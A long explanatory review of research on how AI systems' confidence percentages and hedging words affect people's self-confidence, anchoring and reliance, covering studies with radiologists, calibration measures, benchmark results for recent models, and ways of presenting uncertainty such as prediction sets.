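- The AI decided, and the participant only watched.

In all three, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's, so the AI's percentage for a question could affect their confidence only on later questions.

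The gap between participants' average self-confidence and the AI's confidence of 80.4 percent shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when they worked with the AI, a small to medium effect. In the last 40 questions, which they answered without the AI, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start, so about 70 percent of the shift remained. The experiment took about half an hour, so it can't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

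Who made the decision had no detectable effect on the shift in self-confidence. Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and their self-confidence shifted less than that of participants without feedback (0.32 standard deviations, against 0.53). Once the AI was gone, the remaining shift in the feedback group was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants were right only 64 percent of the time on their own, and the feedback probably reminded them of this.

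Participants' accuracy didn't change over the three stages, so a change in self-confidence also changed how well calibrated they were. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level raised their confidence further above their accuracy. The shift improved calibration for the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI. It also improved calibration for the 44 who were underconfident, up to the point where their confidence matched their accuracy.

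In the first stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). Li and colleagues found no significant correlation in the later stages. Such a weak correlation could have disappeared partly by chance. Losing it would matter most when the decision goes to whichever is more confident, the person or the AI, because that rule works only if confidence reflects accuracy.

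Participants who made the final decision also stated their confidence in it, after seeing the AI's answer. On average, this was within 3.0 points of the AI's average confidence, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. This shift may be reasonable, because 88 percent of their final decisions agreed with the AI, and someone who adopts a calibrated AI's answer has good reason to adopt its confidence too.

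It is less certain that the AI's percentages caused the shift in self-confidence. Everyone worked with the same AI, and no group answered all 120 questions alone. Most participants started below 80 percent, so anything that made them more confident, including practice, would have moved their confidence towards the AI's. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level became less confident. But people who report unusually high confidence in one round tend to report confidence closer to the average in the next, even if the AI has no effect on them. A stronger test would randomly assign people to AIs with different levels of confidence.

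In the first experiment of *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 94 people predicted incomes with an AI's help, and about half of them saw its confidence as well as its answers. The two groups' self-confidence was about equally well calibrated. This is only weak evidence against Li's result, because there were just 20 questions, and a shift in self-confidence could improve some people's calibration and worsen others', leaving the average unchanged.

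### Gaining confidence without seeing a number

AI advice can make people more confident even when it comes without a percentage. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip and randomly chose who received a plan written by a chatbot. Those who received one became more confident in themselves as well as in the AI. Some of this added confidence may have been justified, because people who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans. But many of them failed to notice that the researchers had removed an important step from each of the chatbot's plans.

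*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a much larger rise. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, although leading models got most of them right. The model gave short written answers without a confidence figure.

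When no money was at stake, people without the AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right, compared with 9.2 percent for people who had access to it. Only one experiment measured confidence, asking participants to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. People without the AI gave an average rating of 29.6 and got 28 percent right, so their confidence was realistic on average. People with access to the AI gave an average rating of 75.9 but got 10 percent right, so their confidence was about 66 points too high.

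People were also much less willing to admit they didn't know an answer when they had the AI. In the first experiment, they declined 36 percent of the questions without the AI and 6 percent with it. This difference explains little of the rise in confidence. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without the AI declined 17 percent of the questions. Even if they had rated their confidence at zero every time they declined, their average confidence on the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

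Other participants in that experiment earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked the AI for help slightly less often, but with its help they still got only 17 percent right and declined only 2 percent. That works out to a loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without the AI.

The 75.9 from Marcoccia and colleagues measures confidence in answers that often came from the AI, whereas Li's participants rated their confidence in their own answers before seeing the AI's. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right three times out of four could reasonably be 76 percent confident in its answers. Marcoccia's participants had no way of knowing that the AI got these questions wrong. A low, well-calibrated percentage beside each answer might have warned them, but none of the experiments included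 one.

The drop in accuracy shows that people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. This looks very different from the usual finding that people hold on to their own opinion, but most of them had only a weak opinion to begin with. Without the AI, people were only about 30 percent confident.

### Confident people are harder to correct

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing piece. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, and could change their answer and rating after each. The screen showed the AI's past accuracy, about 76 percent, but gave no percentage for individual answers.

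| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

People who started out more confident were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed with them. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). If people who rated their confidence at 3 switched half the time, those at 4 would switch 37 percent of the time and those at 5 would switch 25 percent of the time. These participants had weak grounds for relying on their confidence, since they rated themselves well above the middle of the scale but got only 37 percent of the puzzles right.

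The result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group, but it agrees with the earlier finding that people who are sure of their first estimate give new evidence less weight. If an AI's confidence also raises people's self-confidence, an AI that is usually right may make its users less willing to accept its corrections.

### Correcting self-confidence in advance

Ma's second experiment tested three ways of making people's confidence in their own answers better match their accuracy. The 241 participants predicted incomes without any AI. One group had to name facts that pointed to the opposite answer, and the most likely reason they could be wrong, before stating their confidence. Another group could bet up to 10 coins on each answer, with 200 coins worth a dollar. The third group started with 20 practice questions. After each one, they learned whether they had been right and whether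 their confidence had suited the result, and at the end they saw a summary. The fourth group only answered and stated their confidence.

The first three groups were all more accurate than the fourth, but only considering the opposite and feedback improved calibration. Ma and colleagues suspect that the bets were too small to matter. The betting rules were also a problem, because participants could earn as much as possible without working out exactly how sure they were. They won or lost the amount they bet, so their best strategy was to bet all 10 coins on every answer they thought more likely right than wrong, whether they were 51 or 99 percent sure.

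Considering the opposite was also more tiring than the other methods. People who had no help judged their own confidence to be more appropriate than the two groups whose calibration had improved judged theirs to be, so people evidently can't be relied on to notice that they need this kind of training.

In the third experiment, 57 people went through the feedback training and 60 did not. Everyone then answered questions, saw an AI's answers with its confidence, and could change their own answers. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. The trained group's final decisions were more accurate than those of the untrained group or the AI alone. The trained group also rejected correct advice less often, but accepted wrong advice about as often as the untrained group.

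The 20 practice questions may simply have taught participants to predict incomes. Most of the gain probably didn't come from using the AI better, because the trained participants were already right 78 percent of the time before they saw its advice, and the advice brought no significant improvement. When their first answer differed from the AI's, their final answers were no more accurate than those of untrained people.

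Training did make participants more likely to go with the more confident answer, whether theirs or the AI's, when the two disagreed. They made fewer errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Even a calibrated AI is often unsure and right, since six in ten of the answers it marks 60 percent are correct. Someone with calibrated confidence who is 70 percent sure of a different answer should still overrule the AI, but she will sometimes reject a correct answer.

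### Whose answer comes first

Anchoring means staying too close to a starting number. If the doctor sees the AI's 87 percent before she examines the patient, she may anchor on it and come down only to 80 when her own findings should have taken her much lower. If she settles on 30 percent first, she may anchor on that and stay near 30 when the AI's evidence should have moved her to 74. In both cases she gives too little weight to the evidence that comes second. Seeing the AI's number first also leaves no record of what she would have thought alone.

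In the first round of a prostate cancer study by Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, 2025), eight radiologists diagnosed 75 scans, saw whether the AI predicted cancer, and then gave a final diagnosis. They disagreed with the AI on about 30 percent of the scans and changed their diagnosis in only 20 percent of those cases. When they overruled the AI, they were right 44 percent of the time, so they would have done somewhat better by accepting its prediction. They seem to have anchored on their own initial diagnoses.

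At least 30 days later, the same radiologists read 100 scans with the AI's prediction visible from the start. They agreed with it on 78.4 percent of the scans, compared with in 75.5 percent of their final diagnoses in the first round. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, they were no more accurate than before. Their confidence was slightly higher, though, at 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.34 when they had read the scans alone.

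These small differences can't be attributed to the order. Before the second round, the radiologists had also seen how their own accuracy compared with the AI's, which might have persuaded them to follow it. Half of the scans were also new, and the AI was right on 76 percent of the second set, compared with 69 percent of the first, so the radiologists may have agreed with it more often because the scans were easier.

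In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) varied, within one experiment, whether radiologists saw an AI's rating before or after reading the mammogram themselves. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI that rated each one on a scale of suspicion. The researchers secretly moved 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's report on the study, *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 readings (36 percent) when they saw it first. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct reading to match the altered rating in 61 of 180 (34 percent).

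The order therefore made little difference here, although with so few readings the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The two figures may also measure slightly different things. A radiologist who sees the AI's wrong rating first and agrees with it might have made the same mistake alone, whereas one who gives up a correct reading has clearly been misled.

Pesapane and colleagues call the second kind of error "anchoring bias", which is confusing because these radiologists abandoned their own starting point, while those in the prostate study held on to theirs. One possible reason is that moving a rating by one category is a smaller concession than changing "no cancer" to "cancer". The 36 and 34 percent shouldn't be taken as rates for ordinary screening, because half the women in this experiment had cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than it would be in practice.

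An AI's answer can also affect which evidence people collect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers the radiologists found fell from 71 to 39 percent, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A doctor who barely looks at part of an image because the AI found nothing there has less evidence of her own to combine with the AI's, and no later correction can fully make up for that.

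Asking for her view first avoids that problem, but she may still tend to hold on to that view. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes an experiment in which people gave their own judgement too much weight even when they knew about their advisers' abilities. The researchers think people accept that an adviser knows more on average, but too often decide that the case in front of them is an exception.

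If a hospital has the doctor record her estimate before she sees the AI's, software can combine the two numbers even if she would have stuck to her own. But her first estimate may still reflect confidence she picked up from the AI on earlier patients. In one part of their chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between a radiologist's readings of the same patient. Such a gap makes it harder to remember the patient, but it may not undo a general shift in confidence. To detect such a shift, the hospital could compare doctors' first estimates with patients' outcomes, both before and after it introduces the AI. If 30 percent of the patients to whom a doctor now gives a 20 percent chance of pneumonia turn out to have it, the software should treat her 20 percent as 30 percent.

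## How accurate are the percentages, and do users notice when they are wrong?

A hospital can check an AI's percentages as it would a doctor's estimates, by comparing them with how the cases turned out. Researchers now do this routinely for language models, and some have also tested what happens when people work with percentages that are too high or too low.

### Measuring the error

Researchers most often measure the accuracy of confidence percentages with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers.

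| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points | 2 |

The expected calibration error is 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 points, usually written as 0.07. It counts gaps in either direction the same, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot is overconfident or underconfident. Subtracting the overall accuracy (73 percent) from the average stated confidence (76 percent) gives +3 points, which means the chatbot is overconfident on average. This figure is smaller because the underconfidence in the bottom group cancels some of the overconfidence in the top group.

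The result also depends on where researchers draw the lines between groups, and a system that always gives the base rate gets a perfect score of zero. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer marked 87 percent scores 0.017 if it is right and 0.757 if it is wrong. The chatbot in the table scores 0.198. If it had marked the three groups 80, 70 and 60 percent, it would have been perfectly calibrated and still scored 0.191. Most of a Brier score can therefore reflect how well a system separates right answers from wrong ones rather than how accurate its percentages are.

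ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used both measures on 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, but their calibration errors were 0.069 and 0.086. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a calibration error of 0.053, lower than any of the models. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had an error of 0.344, although it was newer than several that did much better.

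### The same model on different tasks

By the second half of 2026, some leading models were well calibrated on some tasks. The table shows average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for two models from the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The figures come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), from Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, and from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*

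| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-made portraits | +0.1 | −5.7 |
| Finance questions, with only the relevant documents | +15.6 | +2.3 |
| The same questions, with irrelevant documents added | +18.9 | +7.7 |
| Settling open mathematical conjectures | +51.4 (Ultra version) | Not tested |

Someone who had learned from the portraits that GPT-5.6 Sol's percentages were accurate would have been badly misled by them in the other tasks. On the finance questions where it was given only the relevant documents, it stated a confidence of at least 90 percent for all 123 answers, averaging 98.5 percent, but only 83 percent of the answers were right. The true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller, because Sánchez's grading program marked some correct answers wrong when they were worded unexpectedly. The 123 answers also came from only 41 questions, each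 asked three times.

Fable 5 looks nearly calibrated when all its answers to these questions are averaged, but it was overconfident when it gave percentages in the 80s. Across both versions of the task, it gave 46 answers a confidence between 80 and 89 percent, averaging 86, and only 30 of them (65 percent) were right. Its answers at 90 percent and above were much more reliable.

The conjectures are the most extreme case of overconfidence. Khaitan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then attempt them. After they removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated, the average stated probability was 62 percent, but the model settled only 9 of the remaining 87, or about 10 percent. Its percentages were still useful for choosing where to start, since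 it settled 3 of the 8 problems it had put between 80 and 89 percent but only 2 of the 42 it had put between 50 and 59. The model gave these percentages before attempting the problems, so they don't measure its confidence in a finished answer. On most of the problems it failed to settle, it made only partial progress and did not claim a solution, so a mathematician would have lost time but would not have been led to believe a false proof.

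Figures for the newest models are scarcer. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, had GPT-6 Sol judge whether 9,852 texts contained errors such as false facts or contradictions. It was overconfident, more so than most of the cheaper models in the study, which only choose between fixed verdicts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote anonymous texts. When its stated confidence was 25 percent or higher, it was right 87 percent of the time. That group includes answers with much higher confidence, so the result doesn't show how often answers at 25 percent were right, but a user who ignored every answer below 50 percent could be discarding correct ones.

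Comparing percentages between models is risky too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well models could identify a teenager's writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 88 and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 62, but within each model, confidence was barely related to whether an answer was right (the correlation was −0.14 for Gemini and about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol). A user who asked both and followed the more confident one would mostly have been responding to Gemini's tendency to give high numbers.

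Even so, these results are better than those of a few years ago. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study of older chatbots. An early version of Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. People in the study were also overconfident, but they lowered their estimates after doing badly.

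### Numbers that bunch near 100

Some models give nearly the same confidence number every time. In Kumaran's June 2026 study, Google's Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98 percent of the questions in a hard multiple-choice test. The four models that took this part of the test each got fewer than half of the questions right.

A model can have a fairly low calibration error even when its confidence values bunch together. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had three small models make 2,100 judgements about whether students had understood a mathematics problem. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, nearly all close to 100, and agreed with the human experts 89.5 percent of the time. Its calibration error was therefore only 0.097, but a teacher could hardly use its numbers to find the one judgement in ten that was wrong.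 Claude Haiku 4.5 used 13 values, had a calibration error of 0.042, and gave clearly lower numbers when it was wrong. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident by about 6 points.

Even models that use more of the scale tend to give round numbers. The six models in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, so the difference between a stated 85 and 87 probably means very little.

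Asking a model for a number may contribute to its overconfidence. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave one small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles that lacked the information needed for a definite answer. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of them when it could use words such as "might", in 27 percent when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80 percent when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counted as certain. Larger models may behave differently.

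### Commitment and correctness

A percentage can also be informative about something other than whether the answer is true. Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without telling them that a second step would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to replace it with "I don't know".

The numerical ratings were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one only 51 to 68 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. The ratings were much better, typically by 20 percentage points, at separating answers a model would keep from those it would withdraw. The token probabilities of the same answers separated right from wrong better than the ratings did, at 62 to 80 percent, but they were no better at separating kept answers from withdrawn ones than at separating right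 from wrong.

If a model keeps an answer whenever its confidence is above some level, its confidence will naturally predict that decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. To test whether this explained the result, Kumaran removed the part of the written confidence that the token probabilities could account for. The rest still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but was close to useless for predicting whether the answer was right. The main experiments used models without step-by-step reasoning, including the old GPT-4o, but the pattern also held in four reasoning models. If it holds in current chatbots, a confidence of 87% partly reflects how readily the model will keep its answer, and a user can't separate that part from the rest.

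Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and readers can also judge confidence from phrases in it such as "this might be" and "clearly". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive the wording of each step was with three estimates of the model's internal confidence, based on its internal states, its token probabilities and the consistency of repeated attempts. The wording often did not match these estimates. Reasoning training alone did not improve the match, and neither did most of the prompts that help ordinary models.

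The three estimates of the model's internal confidence also disagreed. For QwQ-32B on a set of very hard questions, they averaged 82, 61 and 70 percent, so it isn't clear what wording would have expressed its confidence faithfully. Wording that matched any of these estimates would still have been badly overconfident, because the model got only 11 percent of the questions right.

### What an inflated percentage does to a correct update

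Suppose that when an AI gives patients an 87 percent chance of pneumonia, only 70 in 100 of them have it. The doctor whose own estimate is 30 percent doesn't know this. If her evidence is independent of the AI's and the base rate is 50 percent, she combines the two estimates and gets 74 percent, as before. But the AI's evidence is worth odds of only 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying her prior odds of 0.43 by 2.33 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50 percent.

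She has followed the updating rule perfectly, but her estimate is 24 points too high. The AI's inflated percentage makes her final odds 2.9 times too large, whatever her prior was. A doctor who gave the AI's evidence as little weight as the average radiologist did in the chest X-ray experiment would have ended at about 44 percent, which is closer to the right answer, but only by luck. If the AI's 87 percent had been accurate, the same habit would have left her estimate far too low.

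### Do people notice?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice wrong percentages, using photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. In the first experiment, 126 people named the city in each photo, saw an AI's answer with a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60 percent in one group, 70 in another and 80 in the third. After ten practice photos, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and then did 30 more photos.

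In the second experiment, another 126 people did the same task, but the researchers told them before the practice photos which kind of AI they had. The participants also learned after each practice photo whether the answer was right, and at the end how accurate the AI had been.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the error: no help | With help | Adopted the AI's advice: no help | With help | Gain in accuracy: no help | With help |
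|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | – | – | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed, slightly fewer than if they had chosen at random among the three options. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right, and people trusted the overconfident, underconfident and accurate versions equally. As one would expect from people who take the percentages at face value, they followed the overconfident AI more, and the underconfident one less, than people followed the AI whose confidence was accurate. Both errors lowered their accuracy by about 5 points.

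With help, about three-quarters recognised the problem, but their decisions did not detectably improve. People warned about the overconfident AI accepted less of its advice, both wrong and right, so they gained about as much accuracy as people who weren't warned. People with the underconfident AI hardly changed what they did.

The warnings reduced trust in the AI's predictions as well as its percentages. Trust in the predictions fell by about one standard deviation when the AI was overconfident and two-thirds of one when it was underconfident, although its accuracy was still 70 percent. People who got the same kind of help with the AI whose percentages were accurate did not lose trust. Li and colleagues suggest that users judge an AI as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

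The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that is right 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 90 percent. That is a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off the AI's average confidence of 80 percent would have thought it was right 60 percent of the time, less often than the 65 percent that people managed on their own, so it made sense for them to follow the AI less. But the example for the underconfident AI exaggerated the gap in the same way, and it should have made people follow that AI much more, which didn't happen.

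Differences between the two experiments could also partly reflect who took part, because the researchers ran them separately and did not randomly assign people to get help or not. "Accurate" here means only that the average confidence equalled the average accuracy, so individual percentages could still have been wrong. Because everyone saw a percentage, the experiments can't show whether people with a miscalibrated AI would have been better off without the percentages.

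### How many cases it takes

People in the first experiment had almost no way to notice the problem, because nobody told them which answers were right. They could only compare the AI's answers with their own. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with it on about half of the photos, whether its percentages averaged 60 or 80. To conclude from this that the AI was overconfident, they would have needed to know their own accuracy.

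Feedback on ten photos doesn't help much either. An AI that gets 7 out of 10 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 40 to 89 percent, so people couldn't tell from the practice photos whether its confidence should be 60, 70 or 80 percent. Those who recognised the problem in the second experiment had probably just remembered what the researchers told them. Large errors are easier to spot, which is probably why the exam-takers in the study by Kapoor and colleagues mostly ignored random confidence scores.

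Suppose the doctor wants to know whether 87 percent of the patients her AI rates at 87 percent have pneumonia, or only 75 percent. Out of 20 such patients, she should expect between two and three without pneumonia if the AI's number is accurate, and five if it is inflated. But an accurate system would produce five or more about 11 percent of the time by chance. Out of 70 patients, she should expect about 9 without pneumonia if the number is accurate, and between 17 and 18 if it is inflated. If she decides that the number is inflated whenever 15 or more patients turn out not to have pneumonia, she will misjudge an accurate system about 3 percent of the time and detect an inflated one about 80 percent of the time. So she needs roughly 70 patients with a number close to 87. If the AI gives such a number to one patient in 20, she will need to see about 1,400 patients.

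She also needs to find out who had pneumonia, and everyday practice can mislead her. If she prescribes antibiotics to everyone with a score of 87% and they all get better, the system will seem to have been right every time, although some had a virus and would have recovered anyway. A hospital that checks the diagnoses independently and pools the records of 20 doctors could collect 70 cases after each doctor had seen about 70 patients. It would have to start again whenever the maker changed the software.

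## Which ways of presenting or combining the estimates work better?

Even an accurate percentage can lead to different decisions depending on how it is presented. An AI system can display "pneumonia: 87 percent", call pneumonia "very likely", list the diagnoses that remain plausible, or give only a recommendation. Software can also combine a doctor's estimate with the AI's, so that the doctor doesn't have to.

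### Words against numbers

When two advisers both call an event "likely", many people conclude that it is "very likely", but when both give it a 60 percent chance, most people conclude the same. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found this difference in eight studies with 7,334 participants. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* describes one of them, in which participants saw two fictional financial advisers' forecasts for a share price and then gave their own on a ten-point scale. When both advisers called a rise "rather likely" (7 on the scale), 29 percent answered 8 or higher, whereas about 10 percent went beyond the advisers' forecasts when those were numbers. The difference also appeared when people forecast real baseball games and when they bet money on a football game.

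Neither habit is always right, because the correct answer depends on the base rate and how much the advisers' evidence overlaps, as it does for the doctor and the AI. Averaging suits advisers who used the same evidence. If their evidence is independent and the base rate is 50 percent, two forecasts of 60 percent should combine to 69 percent. But if the event usually happens 80 percent of the time, the same forecasts should combine to 36 percent, so hearing "likely" twice about such an event should make someone less sure of it.

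People can allow for overlap when it is easy to see. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (Strueder and Windschitl, 2024), 241 online participants used forecasts from two scouts to estimate a tennis team's chance of winning a doubles match. Either each scout had watched a different player, or both scouts had watched both players. Participants moved further towards certainty when the scouts had watched different players, as they should. Forecasts in words again led to more extreme estimates than percentages did, whether or not the evidence overlapped. The Danish doctors, by contrast, did not allow for an overlap that the researchers had told them about. Two scouts watching the same players may be easier to picture than an AI that has already used a dipstick result.

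Some verbal forecasts shift people's estimates in the wrong direction when a second forecaster repeats them. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, gave 597 people one analyst's forecast for a share price and then an identical one from a second analyst. People translated "a chance" as 42 percent on average and "not completely certain" as 52 percent. Yet two forecasts of "a chance" made a rise seem more likely than one did, and two of "not completely certain" made it seem less likely. If the analysts' evidence was independent and the base rate was 50 percent, both shifts should have gone the other way. Teigen and colleagues argue that "a chance" draws attention to the event happening, while "not completely certain" draws attention to it not happening. A second forecast of 30 to 40 percent also raised people's estimates, but the effect was weaker with percentages.

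Teaching people what the words are supposed to mean may not stop the words from affecting their decisions. In the laboratory experiment in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), words changed people's decisions even when people had translated them into the intended percentage. Displaying words and percentages together, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", at least makes the words easier to interpret as intended.

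### Whose "likely"?

A language model and its user may also attach different probabilities to the same word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of eleven expressions stood for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among the models and 37 percent among people. The human average for "possible" is itself misleading, because some people take the word to mean close to zero and others close to 50 percent.

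The probability a model gives when asked to define a word may not match how it uses the word. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead compared the words in models' answers with whether the answers were right. They converted each word into a number using people's ratings of 115 phrases. In seven of eight tests, these numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though often less well than the token probabilities. In the eighth, with GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues then used the models' own record of right and wrong answers to calculate a better number for each word. Software could use these new numbers, but a person reading the answer would still see only the word.

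*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in percentages, using the same models on three sets of factual questions. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to hedge when unsure. A program trained on people's ratings converted the model's wording into percentages.

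| Questions | Calibration error: words | Percentages | Right answer gets higher confidence than wrong one: words | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 81% | 81% |
| NQ-Open | 0.21 | 0.32 | 60% | 74% |
| PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 67% | 79% |

On two of the three sets, the words were closer to the model's true accuracy, but the percentages were better at showing which answers to doubt. Without the instruction to hedge, the words were worse on both measures in all three sets.

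Most chatbot users see neither a percentage nor a deliberate hedge, and have to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read explanations from models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 60 percent of the time, whereas the models' token probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

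In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. To simulate a model that hedges accurately, the researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the internal confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

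However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew little about the topics. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33 percent of the time, while the model's was right 39 percent of the time on the same questions. Like the workers who predicted incomes, they could learn that an answer was doubtful even when they had no better one.

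Developers can train a model to hedge more accurately. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each question, added a word to each answer according to how consistent it was with the others, and trained the model on these edited answers. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation between a model's wording and its consistency and 1 means a perfect match, one small model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions.

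Eikema and colleagues did not test the wording on users, and some of it would probably confuse them. For example, when asked who directed a film, the trained model answered that a certain man was unlikely to have directed it, even though he was its leading candidate. A reader would take this as a denial, but the man's name followed by "25 percent" would have been clear.

### Listing the plausible answers

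A prediction set lists every answer that remains plausible. To build one, developers take past cases with known answers and look up the percentage the AI assigned to the right answer in each. They then find the cut-off that the right answer reached in 90 percent of these cases, with a small correction for sample size. In a new case, the set includes every answer that reaches the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 12 percent, and the AI gives a patient with a cough a 40 percent chance of pneumonia, 30 of bronchitis, 15 of heart failure, 9 of a blood clot and 6 of cancer. The doctor's list would contain only pneumonia, bronchitis and heart failure. If new patients resemble the past ones, lists made this way contain the right diagnosis at least 90 percent of the time on average, even when the AI's percentages are badly calibrated.

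Like calibration, that guarantee holds only on average. If a fifth of cases were hard, the lists could contain the right diagnosis for 98 percent of easy cases but only 58 percent of hard ones, and the overall rate would still be 90 percent. Lists also help little with yes-or-no questions, where the only useful lists are "yes", "no" and both.

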